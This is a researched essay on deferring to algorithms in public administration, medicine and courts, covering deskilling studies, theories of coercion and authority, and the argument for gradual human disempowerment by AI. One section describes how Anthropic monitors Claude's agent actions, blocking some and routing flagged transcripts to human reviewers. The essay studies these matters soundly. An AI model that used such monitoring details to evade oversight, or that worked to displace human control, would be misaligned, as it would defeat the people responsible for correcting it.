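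The statistical model accounted for lasting differences between countries and a steady trend over time. When a country's index rose by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that the database recorded any incident there fell by about 10 percentage points. But the index had no clear relationship with the number of incidents per million people. Niu takes this to mean that digital administration has more effect on whether any failures come to light than on how many do once some have.

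These numbers are weak evidence. The 10-point result is statistically significant only at the lenient 10% level. A second version of the analysis gave a firmer result in the same direction, but it could use only six of the countries, because the other four had incidents either every year or never. The database also covers failures by private companies, and a good online tax form seems unlikely to affect whether newspapers report a chatbot company's mistakes. Niu calls the analysis a plausibility probe, which seems right.

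Even a solid correlation would have two explanations. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 wrong decisions a year and the public hears of one in a hundred, or ten. If better software halves the number of wrong decisions, the public will hear of five. The public will also hear of five if a smooth online complaints procedure wears out half the people who would otherwise have gone to a journalist, but the agency will still be making 1,000 wrong decisions, without anyone needing to hide them deliberately.

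Niu accepts that the data don't show whether government has improved or has become better at hiding its failures, and turns to cases. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, an automated system raised debts against welfare recipients, who then had to prove that they owed nothing. Both Australia and the Netherlands scored very highly on the UN's measures of digital government while the harm built up. These cases show that an agency with few reported problems can be doing serious harm, but not how often this happens. We know about them because the harm became public, and there is no comparable list of agencies that had few reported problems because they worked well.

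A lack of complaints may mean that an agency makes few mistakes. The agency could check by having independent reviewers decide a random sample of its cases again, including cases in which nobody complained.

### Do people lose the skill to judge?

The best evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, because the same doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others, and researchers can count what they find. The doctors look mainly for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software marks suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor moves the camera.

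Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. They looked only at procedures done without AI, comparing roughly three months before the software's introduction with three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) was statistically significant and remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

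This observational study compared two periods that differed in more than the software. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of procedures, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The centres with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest falls, as one would expect if some of their earlier results had been luck. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

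In the study's second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% without it a few months before. Either they had lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. If the later patients did have fewer adenomas, that also explains at least part of the fall in the detection rate without AI.

If the doctors did get worse, it happened within three months. A doctor with almost 28 years of experience, the average in the study, is unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like in that time. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be more a lapse of attention than a loss of knowledge, and it might go away quickly.

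A Norwegian trial gives some support to that idea. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the patients in whom a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

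| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. The two studies don't necessarily conflict. When the researchers measured their unassisted work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Any loss may have been temporary, as Pedersen and colleagues suggest.

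But the trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish decline, to a rise to about 31%. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few procedures in the last phase. They had also been learning for well over a year since the first phase, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, summarised by Pedersen and colleagues, also found no decline in unassisted detection, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. A commentary on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result a reassuring signal, but the doctors could also have improved for other reasons over three years.

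The evidence that AI erodes skill is thin, at least in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of it in only one study, the Polish one. These findings are hard to apply to a welfare office, because a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claimant may never find out, whereas a laboratory tells a doctor whether the growth she removed was an adenoma. Without that feedback, officials' skills could decline unnoticed, but they may also have had less skill to lose.

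Studies of experienced people can't measure the skills that newcomers never acquire. Spain's VioGén system has been running since 2007, so a police officer there could be well into her career and never have assessed the danger to a woman without seeing a score. She may not miss a skill she never had. The sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie similarly thought that people born under a ruler obey out of habit.

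### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the concern from officials to everyone else. It argues that governments and markets respond to what ordinary people want partly because people vote and shop, but also because institutions need them. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight, officials to carry out its orders, and a public that mostly obeys the law without being forced to. This gives people influence even where they can't vote, because a government that treats them badly enough may face strikes, desertion or revolt.

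One argument is that AI could gradually remove a government's need for its people's work and cooperation. If AI systems do most of the work, taxes on their owners' profits could replace taxes on wages, and the government would have less reason to educate its citizens or keep them content. If machines replace police, soldiers and clerks, nobody is left to refuse an order or use discretion to soften a harsh rule. Institutions as a whole could drift away from what people want even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks.

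Kulveit and colleagues think competition would keep shifting decisions from people to machines. A company that insists on human approval for every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defence may fall behind a rival. Eventually, people might still vote and politicians might still sign laws, but AI systems would advise on the laws, write them and carry them out. This extends the earlier distinction between formal and effective authority to a whole population.

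Kulveit and colleagues' main historical evidence is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Political scientists have argued that such states have less need to listen to their citizens. But Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found the oil. Pensioners are a more familiar counterexample. They no longer work and most of them pay less tax than they used to, yet few politicians would dare to ignore them, so votes evidently give people some influence on their own. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old, and that no democracy has ever tried to run with hardly any workers. That is true, but it also means that nobody has evidence of what would happen in such a democracy.

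Even if people notice that they are losing power and try to stop it, Kulveit and colleagues argue that the usual remedies can move the problem from one part of society to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, for example, people depend on the state instead of employers, and the state doesn't need them either. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend money to block regulation.

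*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects to another assumption in accounts of gradual disempowerment, that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose their influence. It argues that the early stages would be turbulent. Millions of people who had lost their jobs would still be able to vote for a while and could slow down AI that way. AI companies would also need customers with money and a working power grid. This is a strong objection to the claim that disempowerment is the default outcome, but a weaker one to the claim that it could happen, since many governments have survived long periods of unrest without giving people what they asked for.

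Much of the dispute is about whether people would react while institutions still depended on them, so it is useful to know how fast people are delegating decisions to machines. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and one AI company has begun to publish something comparable about its own research.

### How much research Claude leads at Anthropic

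In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from below 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

The Chinese technology site IT之家 described how Anthropic measured AI's role in its internal work in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was. The scale, from the research group Epoch AI, runs from no AI involvement to AI working entirely alone. "Led" is the second-highest level, where the AI does most of the task from general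 instructions and a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work entirely alone, but more than 90% of it was at least a collaboration between people and Claude.

A researcher might, for example, ask Claude to test whether a change to the training data improves a model. Claude writes the code, runs the tests and reports back. Claude has led the task, but the researcher keeps her formal authority because she chose the question and can reject the answer. Her effective authority depends on how well she can check the report, which the 26% figure doesn't measure.

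Anthropic's figures on oversight offer limited evidence. In August its agents took more than a billion actions, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 of them before they happened. Other software reviews completed actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50, or one in 2,000, go to a person, as IT之家 reports. The human reviewers therefore depend on software to decide what they read first, much as Niu's Tang emperors depended on someone else. Having software choose the most urgent transcripts makes sense because nobody could read all 100,000, and researchers presumably also look at the work they asked for.

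The ratings also call for caution because a Claude model rated the work of Claude models, and it could be too generous or too strict in a way that human raters would notice. The rise from under 1% to 26% may overstate the change, since a task that was already close to "led" in February needed only a small change to be rated "led" later. That 26% of the work is also not necessarily the most important part.

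Outsiders can't check much of this yet. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to give evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its internal risk teams have. One evaluator, METR, has already studied the related question of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had more than one plausible reading.

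The estimate is good evidence that people can hand over a lot of skilled work within months when the tools improve quickly, but it isn't evidence that Anthropic's researchers have lost the ability to do the work or that they accept results they should reject. Finding that out would require tests like those the Polish and Norwegian doctors went through, or a count of how many planted mistakes the researchers catch.

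### Taking decisions back

People have also taken back decisions they had delegated to machines. Poland abolished its profiling of unemployed people, and the Dutch tax authority dropped its risk model. The Dutch reversal is little evidence against the bleaker predictions, because childcare benefit goes mainly to parents who work and pay taxes. The Polish reversal is stronger evidence, because the people profiled were unemployed and so among those whose labour and taxes the state needed least. The government still gave way, if only to the auditors and judges who had found fault with the scheme. Formal authority remained useful even though hardly anyone on the front line had used it for years.

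Both reversals were slow, though, and they depended on people outside the agency who did not use the software. An investigating judge who gets her summary of the files from the same system that chose them would find it harder to see what had gone wrong.

Handing over some decisions can also give people more control over the ones they care about. An emperor who answered every letter himself would have had no time to think about a famine. A police chief who spends less time working out risk scores can spend more on deciding how many officers to assign to protecting women, which affects far more women than any single score. But this won't happen if managers use the time the software saves to give each official more files.

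People must also be able to take back a decision they have handed to a machine, which depends on both legal authority and skill. A ministry that has kept the legal right to switch off its software can't use that right if nobody remembers how to do the job. The Polish profiling lasted only five years, so many clerks must have remembered working without it. If Spanish police switched off VioGén tomorrow, they would have far fewer such people. They could prepare with fairly little effort by having officers write down their own view of a few cases each month before seeing the score. The women would still get whatever protection the score called for, and over the years the police would learn whether their officers' judgement was getting better or worse.

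## Is it an imposition when people defer to a machine without being forced?

Suppose a police force keeps its officers in practice at making their own judgments and lets them depart from a machine's score whenever they like, but they still follow it nearly every time. An imposition here means making someone live under a choice that is not their own, with or without force. People disagree about what counts as one, so they may disagree about whether anything has been imposed on these officers.

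Fourneret and Yvert (2019) argue in *Digital Normativity* that people could lose control of their decisions without being forced to give it up. Their main example comes from Belgium, where judges use an algorithm's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend to help decide whether to release him early. A judge who goes against the estimate and turns out to be wrong may have to explain why she preferred her own view to one that people consider more objective.

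### From useful advice to voluntary servitude

The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Algorithms set norms. They repeat the trends in their training data, they treat people as data without regard to their reasons, and they sometimes outperform human experts, so that relying on them alone can seem reasonable.
2. People learn through experience to judge for themselves and answer for what they do, and algorithms are now a large part of that experience.
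3. People may be glad to hand over decisions that are tiring or morally difficult. Those who would rather decide for themselves take on so much extra responsibility by overriding an algorithm that they can't do it in practice.
4. Later generations, who have never known anything else, will find this normal.
5. The arrangement spreads through habit and gradual changes in practice, without "brutal or violent physical or moral means".
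6. People could therefore stop being the authors of their own decisions without anyone forcing them, and without noticing.

Fourneret and Yvert present this as a danger, but they think algorithms can also help people judge for themselves, as when a search engine lets someone read widely and form her own opinion. They were more cautious in the published version (Fourneret and Yvert, 2020), where they wrote that this kind of government "would not impose itself" violently and that disobedience might become "difficult or even no longer possible".

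Fourneret and Yvert think losing the power to decide would matter even if the algorithms were good, because that power is different from expertise. Deciding means acting while in doubt and accepting that one may be wrong. People who leave this to a more efficient system give up the chance to learn from their errors, which Fourneret and Yvert, following Rousseau, consider an essential part of being human. This may be true, but it doesn't show that anyone has imposed the loss. A pianist who stops practising also loses something valuable, and that may be nobody's fault.

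The three ways of setting norms in the first premise work differently. If a welfare agency has refused most claims from seasonal workers, software trained on its records will predict a refusal for the next one. That prediction describes what officials usually do, and it becomes a norm only when an official treats the usual decision as the right one. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical Normativity/Normality* similarly distinguishes what seems normal from what seems right, and argues that how people design and use AI can affect both. Shopping recommendations work through a loop. The software records what a customer bought but not why, its suggestions influence what she buys next, and those purchases become data for later suggestions. When an algorithm outperforms experts, its record gives people a reason to follow it, though not necessarily a sufficient one.

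The claim that people can't override an algorithm in practice is too strong in general. Americans surveyed blamed a judge about equally for wrongly rejecting an algorithm's advice and for wrongly accepting it, and real judges override risk scores fairly often. The claim is more plausible for the Polish job-centre clerks, who feared their supervisors and hardly ever changed a profile.

Fourneret and Yvert base their premise about later generations on La Boétie's sixteenth-century essay *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, in which he asked why whole nations obey a tyrant who has only the power they give him. Part of his answer was custom. He compared people to racehorses that first bite the bit and later enjoy showing off their harness. Fourneret and Yvert quote his remark that later generations do willingly what their predecessors did because they had to. But that passage begins with people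 who submit "under constraint and by force", so custom prolongs a conquest that has already happened. Fourneret and Yvert acknowledge that their own account involves no conquest, so La Boétie supports what they say about habit but not their claim that servitude can begin without force.

He also thought custom was only part of the explanation. The secret of domination, as he called it, was a chain of people who profit from it. Five or six people have influence with the tyrant, six hundred profit under them, six thousand profit under the six hundred, and eventually millions have something to lose. The counterparts today might be a contractor who sells a scoring system, a manager who uses it to meet a target, and an official who no longer has to make a hard decision alone.

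La Boétie's remedy, as his modern editor summarises it, is for people to withdraw their consent. This could work against a tyrant because his subjects supply his power. Officials could similarly refuse as a group to follow a score. A woman whom the police have rated as low risk can't do this, because she never agreed to follow the score and the police can act on it whatever she thinks. "Voluntary servitude" might therefore describe some officials, but hardly the people whose cases they decide.

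### Coercion, manipulation, domination and structural constraint

Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. It can be physical, as when someone locks another person in a room, or work through the will, as when a robber says "your money or your life". Almost all theorists assume that only a person or a group can coerce, so a storm that keeps someone indoors doesn't coerce her.

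Robert Nozick's 1969 account, which has influenced nearly all later work, covers only coercion through the will. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a man coerces a woman if he aims to stop her from doing something and tells her that he will make her regret it, and she believes him and holds back partly for that reason. This requires a coercer with aims. Earlier theorists took a wider view. The legal philosopher Hans Kelsen counted detaining people and confiscating their property as coercive acts, even though the people subjected to them may have no choice to make. *Coercion as enforcement* argues that stopping people by force and putting pressure on their will are two different ideas of coercion.

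Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from both coercion and rational persuasion, but they disagree about how to define it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most definitions treat it as bypassing someone's reason, tricking her or putting pressure on her. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum offer an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence, which the person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers an advertisement that exploits a bias its viewers don't know they have, but not nagging or guilt trips, which are hard to miss. Some definitions require an agent because they refer to the manipulator's concealed intentions. Hidden influence might not require one, since software that has learned to show people whatever keeps them watching could affect them in ways nobody planned.

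Domination is a power that someone can have without using it. *Does a Mugger Dominate?* quotes the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition that one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that she is in a position to make. A slave owner who is kind still dominates his slaves. The paper explains that the idea expresses an old Roman concern about depending on the will of others, so in its usual form it requires a dominator who has a will. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) lists "Who, or what, can dominate?" among the main disputes about the concept. Justice Everywhere's *The Capitalist Cage* points out that the powerful need not be to blame for having this power.

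Structural constraint can occur without anyone intending it. Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, takes the idea from feminist political philosophers such as Iris Marion Young. Many people's separate actions can leave one group with far fewer options than others, through power that is "not exercised by any specific agent". For example, every landlord in a town might reject applicants with low credit scores, each for ordinary business reasons, and leave a family with nowhere to live. Jørgensen thinks this is still a problem of justice, even though none of the landlords intended it.

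### The official, the citizen and the user

A welfare official thinks a fraud score is wrong but does not override it. If she holds back because her manager has told her he will mark her down for every override, Nozick's conditions for coercion are met. But some philosophers think only an illegitimate threat can coerce, so an employer who says "do your job or I'll fire you" coerces nobody. On their view, whether the manager coerces the official depends on what her job is. If the law requires her to use her own judgement, he is threatening to punish her for doing her job.

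An official is under a structural constraint, not coerced, if she follows a score merely because she fears a bad newspaper story or has forty files to finish by five o'clock. A legislature set the budget, a company designed the software and a ministry set the targets, and perhaps none of them wanted her to stop thinking. If she follows the score because she has compared it with past outcomes and found it reliable, probably none of the four concepts applies.

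The software might also fill in "refuse" before she opens the file. Such a default isn't justified merely because, as its defenders can say, a form has to start with something in the box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges with the example of a man on a crowded underground train, who is bound to bump into other passengers but isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door. A ministry that chooses "refuse" because it expects tired officials to leave it there without noticing its influence on them is manipulating them. A ministry that picked it without thinking probably isn't, though the effect on claimants could be the same.

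The claimant doesn't defer to the score, and she may not know it exists. If the agency empties her bank account without warning to recover a supposed overpayment, it has coerced her on Kelsen's view. It has not on Nozick's, because nobody gave her a threat to respond to. An agency shouldn't be able to avoid the charge of coercion by giving people less warning, so Kelsen's older view seems to fit her case better. Whether the agency also dominates her depends on the limits to its power. If she can get its reasons and appeal quickly to someone who can overrule it, it has less scope to treat her as it likes.

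Perhaps the agency warns her that it will stop her benefit unless she takes a course that the software has chosen. Philosophers decide whether this is a threat or an offer by asking whether it would leave her worse off than some baseline. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and one day promises to spare him if he performs some task. This is an offer compared with the slave's usual morning, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat him. Likewise, if the claimant is entitled to the money without taking the course, the agency is threatening her, even if it has treated people this way for years. The software can't determine what she is entitled to, although it can predict whether the course will help her find work.

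A woman whom Spanish police rate as low risk is in a different position, because they withhold protection from her but don't use force against her. She lives under a choice that isn't hers, but that would be just as true if an officer had assessed her without software, since she never had the authority to send police. So her complaint has to be about how well they decided, or whether they had the right to decide in that way, and not simply that someone else decided.

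Someone who asks a chatbot which of two laptops to buy can ignore the answer without penalty. If she follows it because she finds the reasons convincing, she has taken advice, as she might from a friend. If a manufacturer has secretly paid for the chatbot to favour its laptop, the manufacturer and the chatbot's owner are manipulating her. The case of the traveller whom an airline hurries into buying a ticket is closer to manipulation than to advice. Rouvroy and Berns call the traveller's consent "adhesion by default". A user's options can also shrink without anyone deceiving her. If every shop in town has closed because other people buy online, she can reject any particular recommendation but can't go back to the shops.

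### Can something without a will impose anything?

A critic could accept all of this and still say that no machine has imposed anything on anyone. VioGén has no aims and can't threaten an officer who overrides it. Any power belongs to the people who configured it. Describing an algorithm as "imposing its efficacy", as Fourneret and Yvert do, hides their role and helps officials excuse themselves by blaming "the algorithm".

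Fourneret and Yvert concede much of this. They write that algorithms do not decide alone, and they propose a remedy, ethics by design, that places philosophers and ethicists in the groups that develop the technology. That would be pointless unless the developers had considerable control over what the technology does.

The critic seems right about who does the imposing, but this doesn't show that nobody does. A claimant who loses her benefit because her score crossed a threshold is subject to the choice of whoever set it. If anything, the objection helps her, because it identifies someone she can complain about.

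Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, takes a similar view of most systems. He writes that they "do not spring up from the ground like mushrooms", and that when we say a system exercises power, we usually mean that it enables its designers or the people who deploy it to do so. But he makes an exception for advanced AI systems that make decisions their designers can't foresee or control.

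Lazar's example is a method of training language models. The model writes two answers to each of many prompts. Another copy of the model ranks the answers against written principles, and the developers use the rankings to train the model further. Because the principles overlap and conflict, the model does much of the interpreting. Lazar thinks that when the model later refuses a user's request, both the company and the model are exercising power over her. He adds that this doesn't make the model morally responsible.

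Even in these cases, people still hold much of the power. A dog's owner can't foresee every bite, but she chose to keep the dog and can put it on a lead. A company that can retrain or withdraw its model is in a similar position.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many organisations act separately. Suppose a hundred employers buy the same hiring software, and each sets a cut-off that would be reasonable if it were the only one using it. Together they shut the same man out of nearly every job he applies for, though any one of them could hire him. If an imposition requires someone who intends the result, nobody has imposed unemployment on him. A follower of Young can reply that the man's situation is still unjust and that the employers should help change it.

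### Deference that people would endorse

People hand over decisions all the time without becoming less free. A woman who follows her accountant's advice has used her judgement in deciding whom to trust, and she would have little time for anything else if she checked every figure. On this view, her deference is a free choice, however rarely she departs from the advice, if she would still approve of deferring after considering how good the advice is, whom it benefits and what she gives up by relying on it.

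Lazar gives this view some support. He thinks that if someone could resist a governing power and doesn't, this indicates "at least a minimal level of endorsement". But failing to resist indicates endorsement only if resisting is a real option. If an official would lose an hour's work and her manager's goodwill by overriding a score, her leaving it alone tells us little about what she endorses.

A further problem is that habit might produce the approval, as with La Boétie's racehorses. A clerk who has never worked without scores may approve of them only because she can't imagine the job any other way. But people also grow up with vaccines and traffic lights, and their approval of those isn't worthless. A fairer test would be to show the clerk the software's mistakes, let her work without it for a month, and then ask her again. Fourneret and Yvert would object that she would still be deferring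 blindly, because nobody can follow the reasoning of a large neural network. But she could examine its record, which is how most people decide whether to trust a surgeon.

Passing this test would show that the clerk chose to defer, but the claimant still wouldn't have chosen the result. The woman who defers to her accountant bears the consequences herself, whereas most of the consequences of an official's deference fall on someone else. The claimant has at most endorsed the arrangement indirectly, by voting in elections for the legislature that approved it, and some claimants can't vote. Reflective endorsement therefore answers worries about the user well, worries about the official partly, and worries about the citizen poorly.

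### Options that someone removes in advance

Lazar takes a position between calling unforced deference free and calling it servitude. He defines power roughly as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options, beliefs and desires. Political philosophers have mostly asked what justifies rulers who give orders and punish people who disobey. But rulers can also arrange things so that nobody can disobey, which Lazar calls pre-emptive governance.

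His main example is Horizons, a virtual world run by Meta, which keeps users' avatars from getting too close to one another. Meta could have banned groping and punished offenders, but it made groping impossible instead. Designers can also create new options, or make some options easier to choose than others and keep adjusting them to each user's behaviour. The legal scholar Karen Yeung calls this last technique "hypernudging".

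Lazar then imagines Pre-Emptopolis, where people spend most of their lives in a virtual world. Its software prevents assault, theft and any message that breaks the designers' rules. The designers need no police or punishments, and no resident has a duty to obey the law, because nobody can break it. Residents could still reasonably ask what gives the designers the right to decide all this. If so, a system of rule can need justification even when it never forces anyone to do anything.

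Lazar thinks such power can still protect people from one another, and that those who hold it can justify it if they pursue good ends, follow procedures that let people hold them to account, and have the community's authority to govern. He thinks meeting these conditions takes more deliberate effort when people are governed through software. Like Rouvroy and Berns, he contrasts governing through software with law, which people can read and break. When a designer removes an option, people can't know about the restriction or resist it unless somebody deliberately makes that possible.

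Lazar's account doesn't apply directly to risk scores. It covers systems through which people deal with one another, such as social networks and online marketplaces, and he explicitly excludes software that helps a judge decide on bail or an agency allocate its resources. The account can still be useful by analogy where an institution has removed one of an official's options, as with the Spanish rule against lowering risk levels. There the ministry has made the decision in advance, even if it never threatens an officer. The analogy is much weaker for an American judge who can reject the score.

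In a reply to Lazar, Jørgensen argues that governments restricted what people could do without explicitly forbidding it long before they had algorithms. Well into the 1880s, American law prevented married women from having their own bank accounts by defining a wife as an extension of her husband's legal person. Women could not get credit in their own name until 1974.

Jørgensen distinguishes options that exist only if an institution recognises them, such as marrying or having credit, from general ones such as speaking. Nobody can get married in a country that doesn't recognise the marriage, but people can usually find a way to speak. When Chinese protesters faced censorship in 2022, they held up blank sheets of paper, and their supporters got past online filters by repeatedly posting "good", "yes" and "correct".

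Access to a job programme is also an option that exists only if an institution recognises it. A Polish jobseeker whose profile ruled out a training course could not find a way around this, and nobody had to use force to keep him out. That looks like an imposition, although an ordinary form with the same categories would have had the same effect.

### Who experiences the force?

Fourneret and Yvert's example of the Belgian judge also involves a prisoner. If the judge follows the estimate and refuses early release, the prisoner stays in a cell, and guards will stop him if he tries to leave. "No violent means" may accurately describe how the judge came to rely on the algorithm, but it leaves out what happens to the prisoner.

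Bellanova, Irion and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence*, discuss several cases in which force and software are used together. In a photograph that the US immigration enforcement agency posted in 2019, an agent presses a handcuffed person's fingers against a fingerprint reader. The agency uses force to get the data, before any calculation takes place. In video from an American drone over Yemen, software has marked objects as possible targets. Explaining why the people in these cases comply doesn't require a theory of habit.

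Lucy Suchman examines a 2010 newspaper caption that describes soldiers' remote-controlled armed robots as "helping to keep humans away from danger". "Humans" here refers to the operators and excludes the people they shoot at. Calling an algorithmic system non-violent because the officials who use it are under no threat similarly leaves out the people it is used on.

Fourneret and Yvert could reply that they were explaining how reliance on algorithms spreads, not what courts and police do with the results. That is a fair defence, but it means the sentence can't show that the results are applied without force, just as clerks' habitual acceptance of a ruler's orders doesn't show that he rules without violence.

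The group disagree about how widely to apply the word "violence". Kristina Irion points out that their discussion uses it for physical harm, discrimination and much else, and that the violence often comes from the people using an algorithm rather than the algorithm itself. She suggests keeping the word for algorithms that are meant to harm people and do so, and finding other names for unfairness and exploitation. She adds that if nearly all uses of data were violent, critics could not propose a non-violent alternative. Rune Saugmann replies that the term usefully draws attention to harmful practices that the usual definition would miss, such as YouTube's role in spreading extremism, which Google did not intend.

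Irion's narrower usage seems better here. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) also lists loss of agency separately from violence that people commit with the help of technology. Arresting someone and keeping him in a cell involve force in the ordinary sense, so the prisoner's case doesn't depend on a broader definition. Cutting off someone's income usually doesn't involve violence, though it may do more damage than a night in a cell. Kelsen's idea of coercion covers some of these cases, because a state that demands repayment of a benefit can collect the debt against the person's will. "Coercion" fits less well when an agency stops paying, but the claimant is still subject to a decision she didn't make.

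It also matters how much of the force is due to the software. Police arrested people and judges jailed them long before anyone calculated a score. A score adds force only when it helps lead a judge to imprison someone she would otherwise have released, although a defendant she would have imprisoned anyway may still object to prison. Research on American courts suggests that scores have changed judges' decisions only modestly so far, so they may have added force against relatively few defendants, though those defendants could have a very serious complaint.

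### Where the sides part

People who deny that machines impose anything usually assume that an imposition needs someone who wills it. Fourneret and Yvert must reject that assumption to claim that habit alone can create servitude. If they accept it, they can still criticise the ministry that sets a threshold or the manager who punishes overrides, but they need evidence of what the ministry or manager did.

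A second disagreement is about whether approval counts when it comes from someone who grew up with the system. Those who think it does will regard a clerk who is content with the software as free, while followers of La Boétie will want to know whether she would feel the same after working without it. Both sides could accept the result of a trial, provided she could refuse the software afterwards without being penalized.

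The view that unforced deference is harmless assumes that the person who defers also lives with the result. This is usually true of someone choosing a laptop, but when a judge defers to a risk score in deciding whether to release a prisoner, it is the prisoner who lives with the result. The judge's freedom to disagree with the score does not give the prisoner any power to reject it.

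## Is it legitimate to defer to a system that decides better than people do?

Suppose a judge keeps a prisoner locked up because of a risk score that predicts reoffending better than she does. The prisoner can't reject the score, but he couldn't have rejected her opinion either. If she relied on her own opinion in every case, she would release more dangerous people and hold more harmless ones. When an official ignores a more accurate system to preserve her own authority, her mistakes harm other people.

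If a system decides better than people do, that is a serious argument for deferring to it, and most people accept a similar argument when a doctor relies on a blood test. The dispute is about whether deciding better is enough for legitimacy, which gives a decision-maker the right to decide for others.

### Raz's account of authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how deciding better could justify authority. He called it the service conception because he thought authorities should help people do what they already have reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes its central claim, the "normal justification thesis". The thesis holds that a person normally has authority over someone who would probably act better on her own reasons by treating that person's directives as binding than by deciding for herself.

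*Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. A member wants the marina to run well, and the board presumably knows more about running it than she does. The board should base its rule on reasons that members already have, such as safety. Once the board has weighed those reasons, its rule replaces them. A member who obeys only when she agrees that a slide looks dangerous is still using her own judgement, so she gains nothing from the board's.

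In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. Placani explains that Raz's answer includes two more conditions. First, acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. This may hold for water slides but not for choosing a husband. Second, people must be able to find out by reasonable inquiry that the authority meets the test, because otherwise they might obey the right authority only by luck.

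### Can a predictive system pass the test?

A welfare official has good reason to pay people who are entitled to a benefit and to refuse those who aren't. If software identifies entitled claimants more reliably than she does, she will act on those reasons better by following it. Her own independence is also a weak justification for deciding a stranger's case badly. So a predictive system could pass Raz's test fairly easily, at least for the official.

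However, a prediction alone doesn't determine what someone should do. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) applies Raz's distinction between theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, and practical authorities, which give them reasons to act. A good risk score gives a police officer a reason to believe that a man has, say, a 12% chance of attacking his former partner. Whether the officer should guard her depends on the level of risk that warrants protection. An officer who also follows a set threshold for this is deferring to whoever set it.

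The test is hardest to apply when people disagree about the aim. Suppose 100 of the prisoners due for early release would reoffend, and a court can choose between two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners held | 200 | 100 |
| Held who would have reoffended | 60 | 40 |
| Held who would not have reoffended | 140 | 60 |

One system may stop 20 more people from reoffending than another but keep 80 more harmless people in prison. More data won't show which system is better until someone decides whether stopping one reoffender is worth holding four harmless people. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, argue that reasonable people will disagree about this trade-off, partly because they disagree about how prison affects a person's job prospects, mental health and relationships.

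A follower of Raz could reply that one answer might still be correct, however much people argue about it. But Raz also requires that people be able to find out whether an authority meets his test, and a judge can't tell whether System A helps her act on the right reasons if she can't tell what the right balance of reasons is. Placani raises a similar difficulty about authorities in general.

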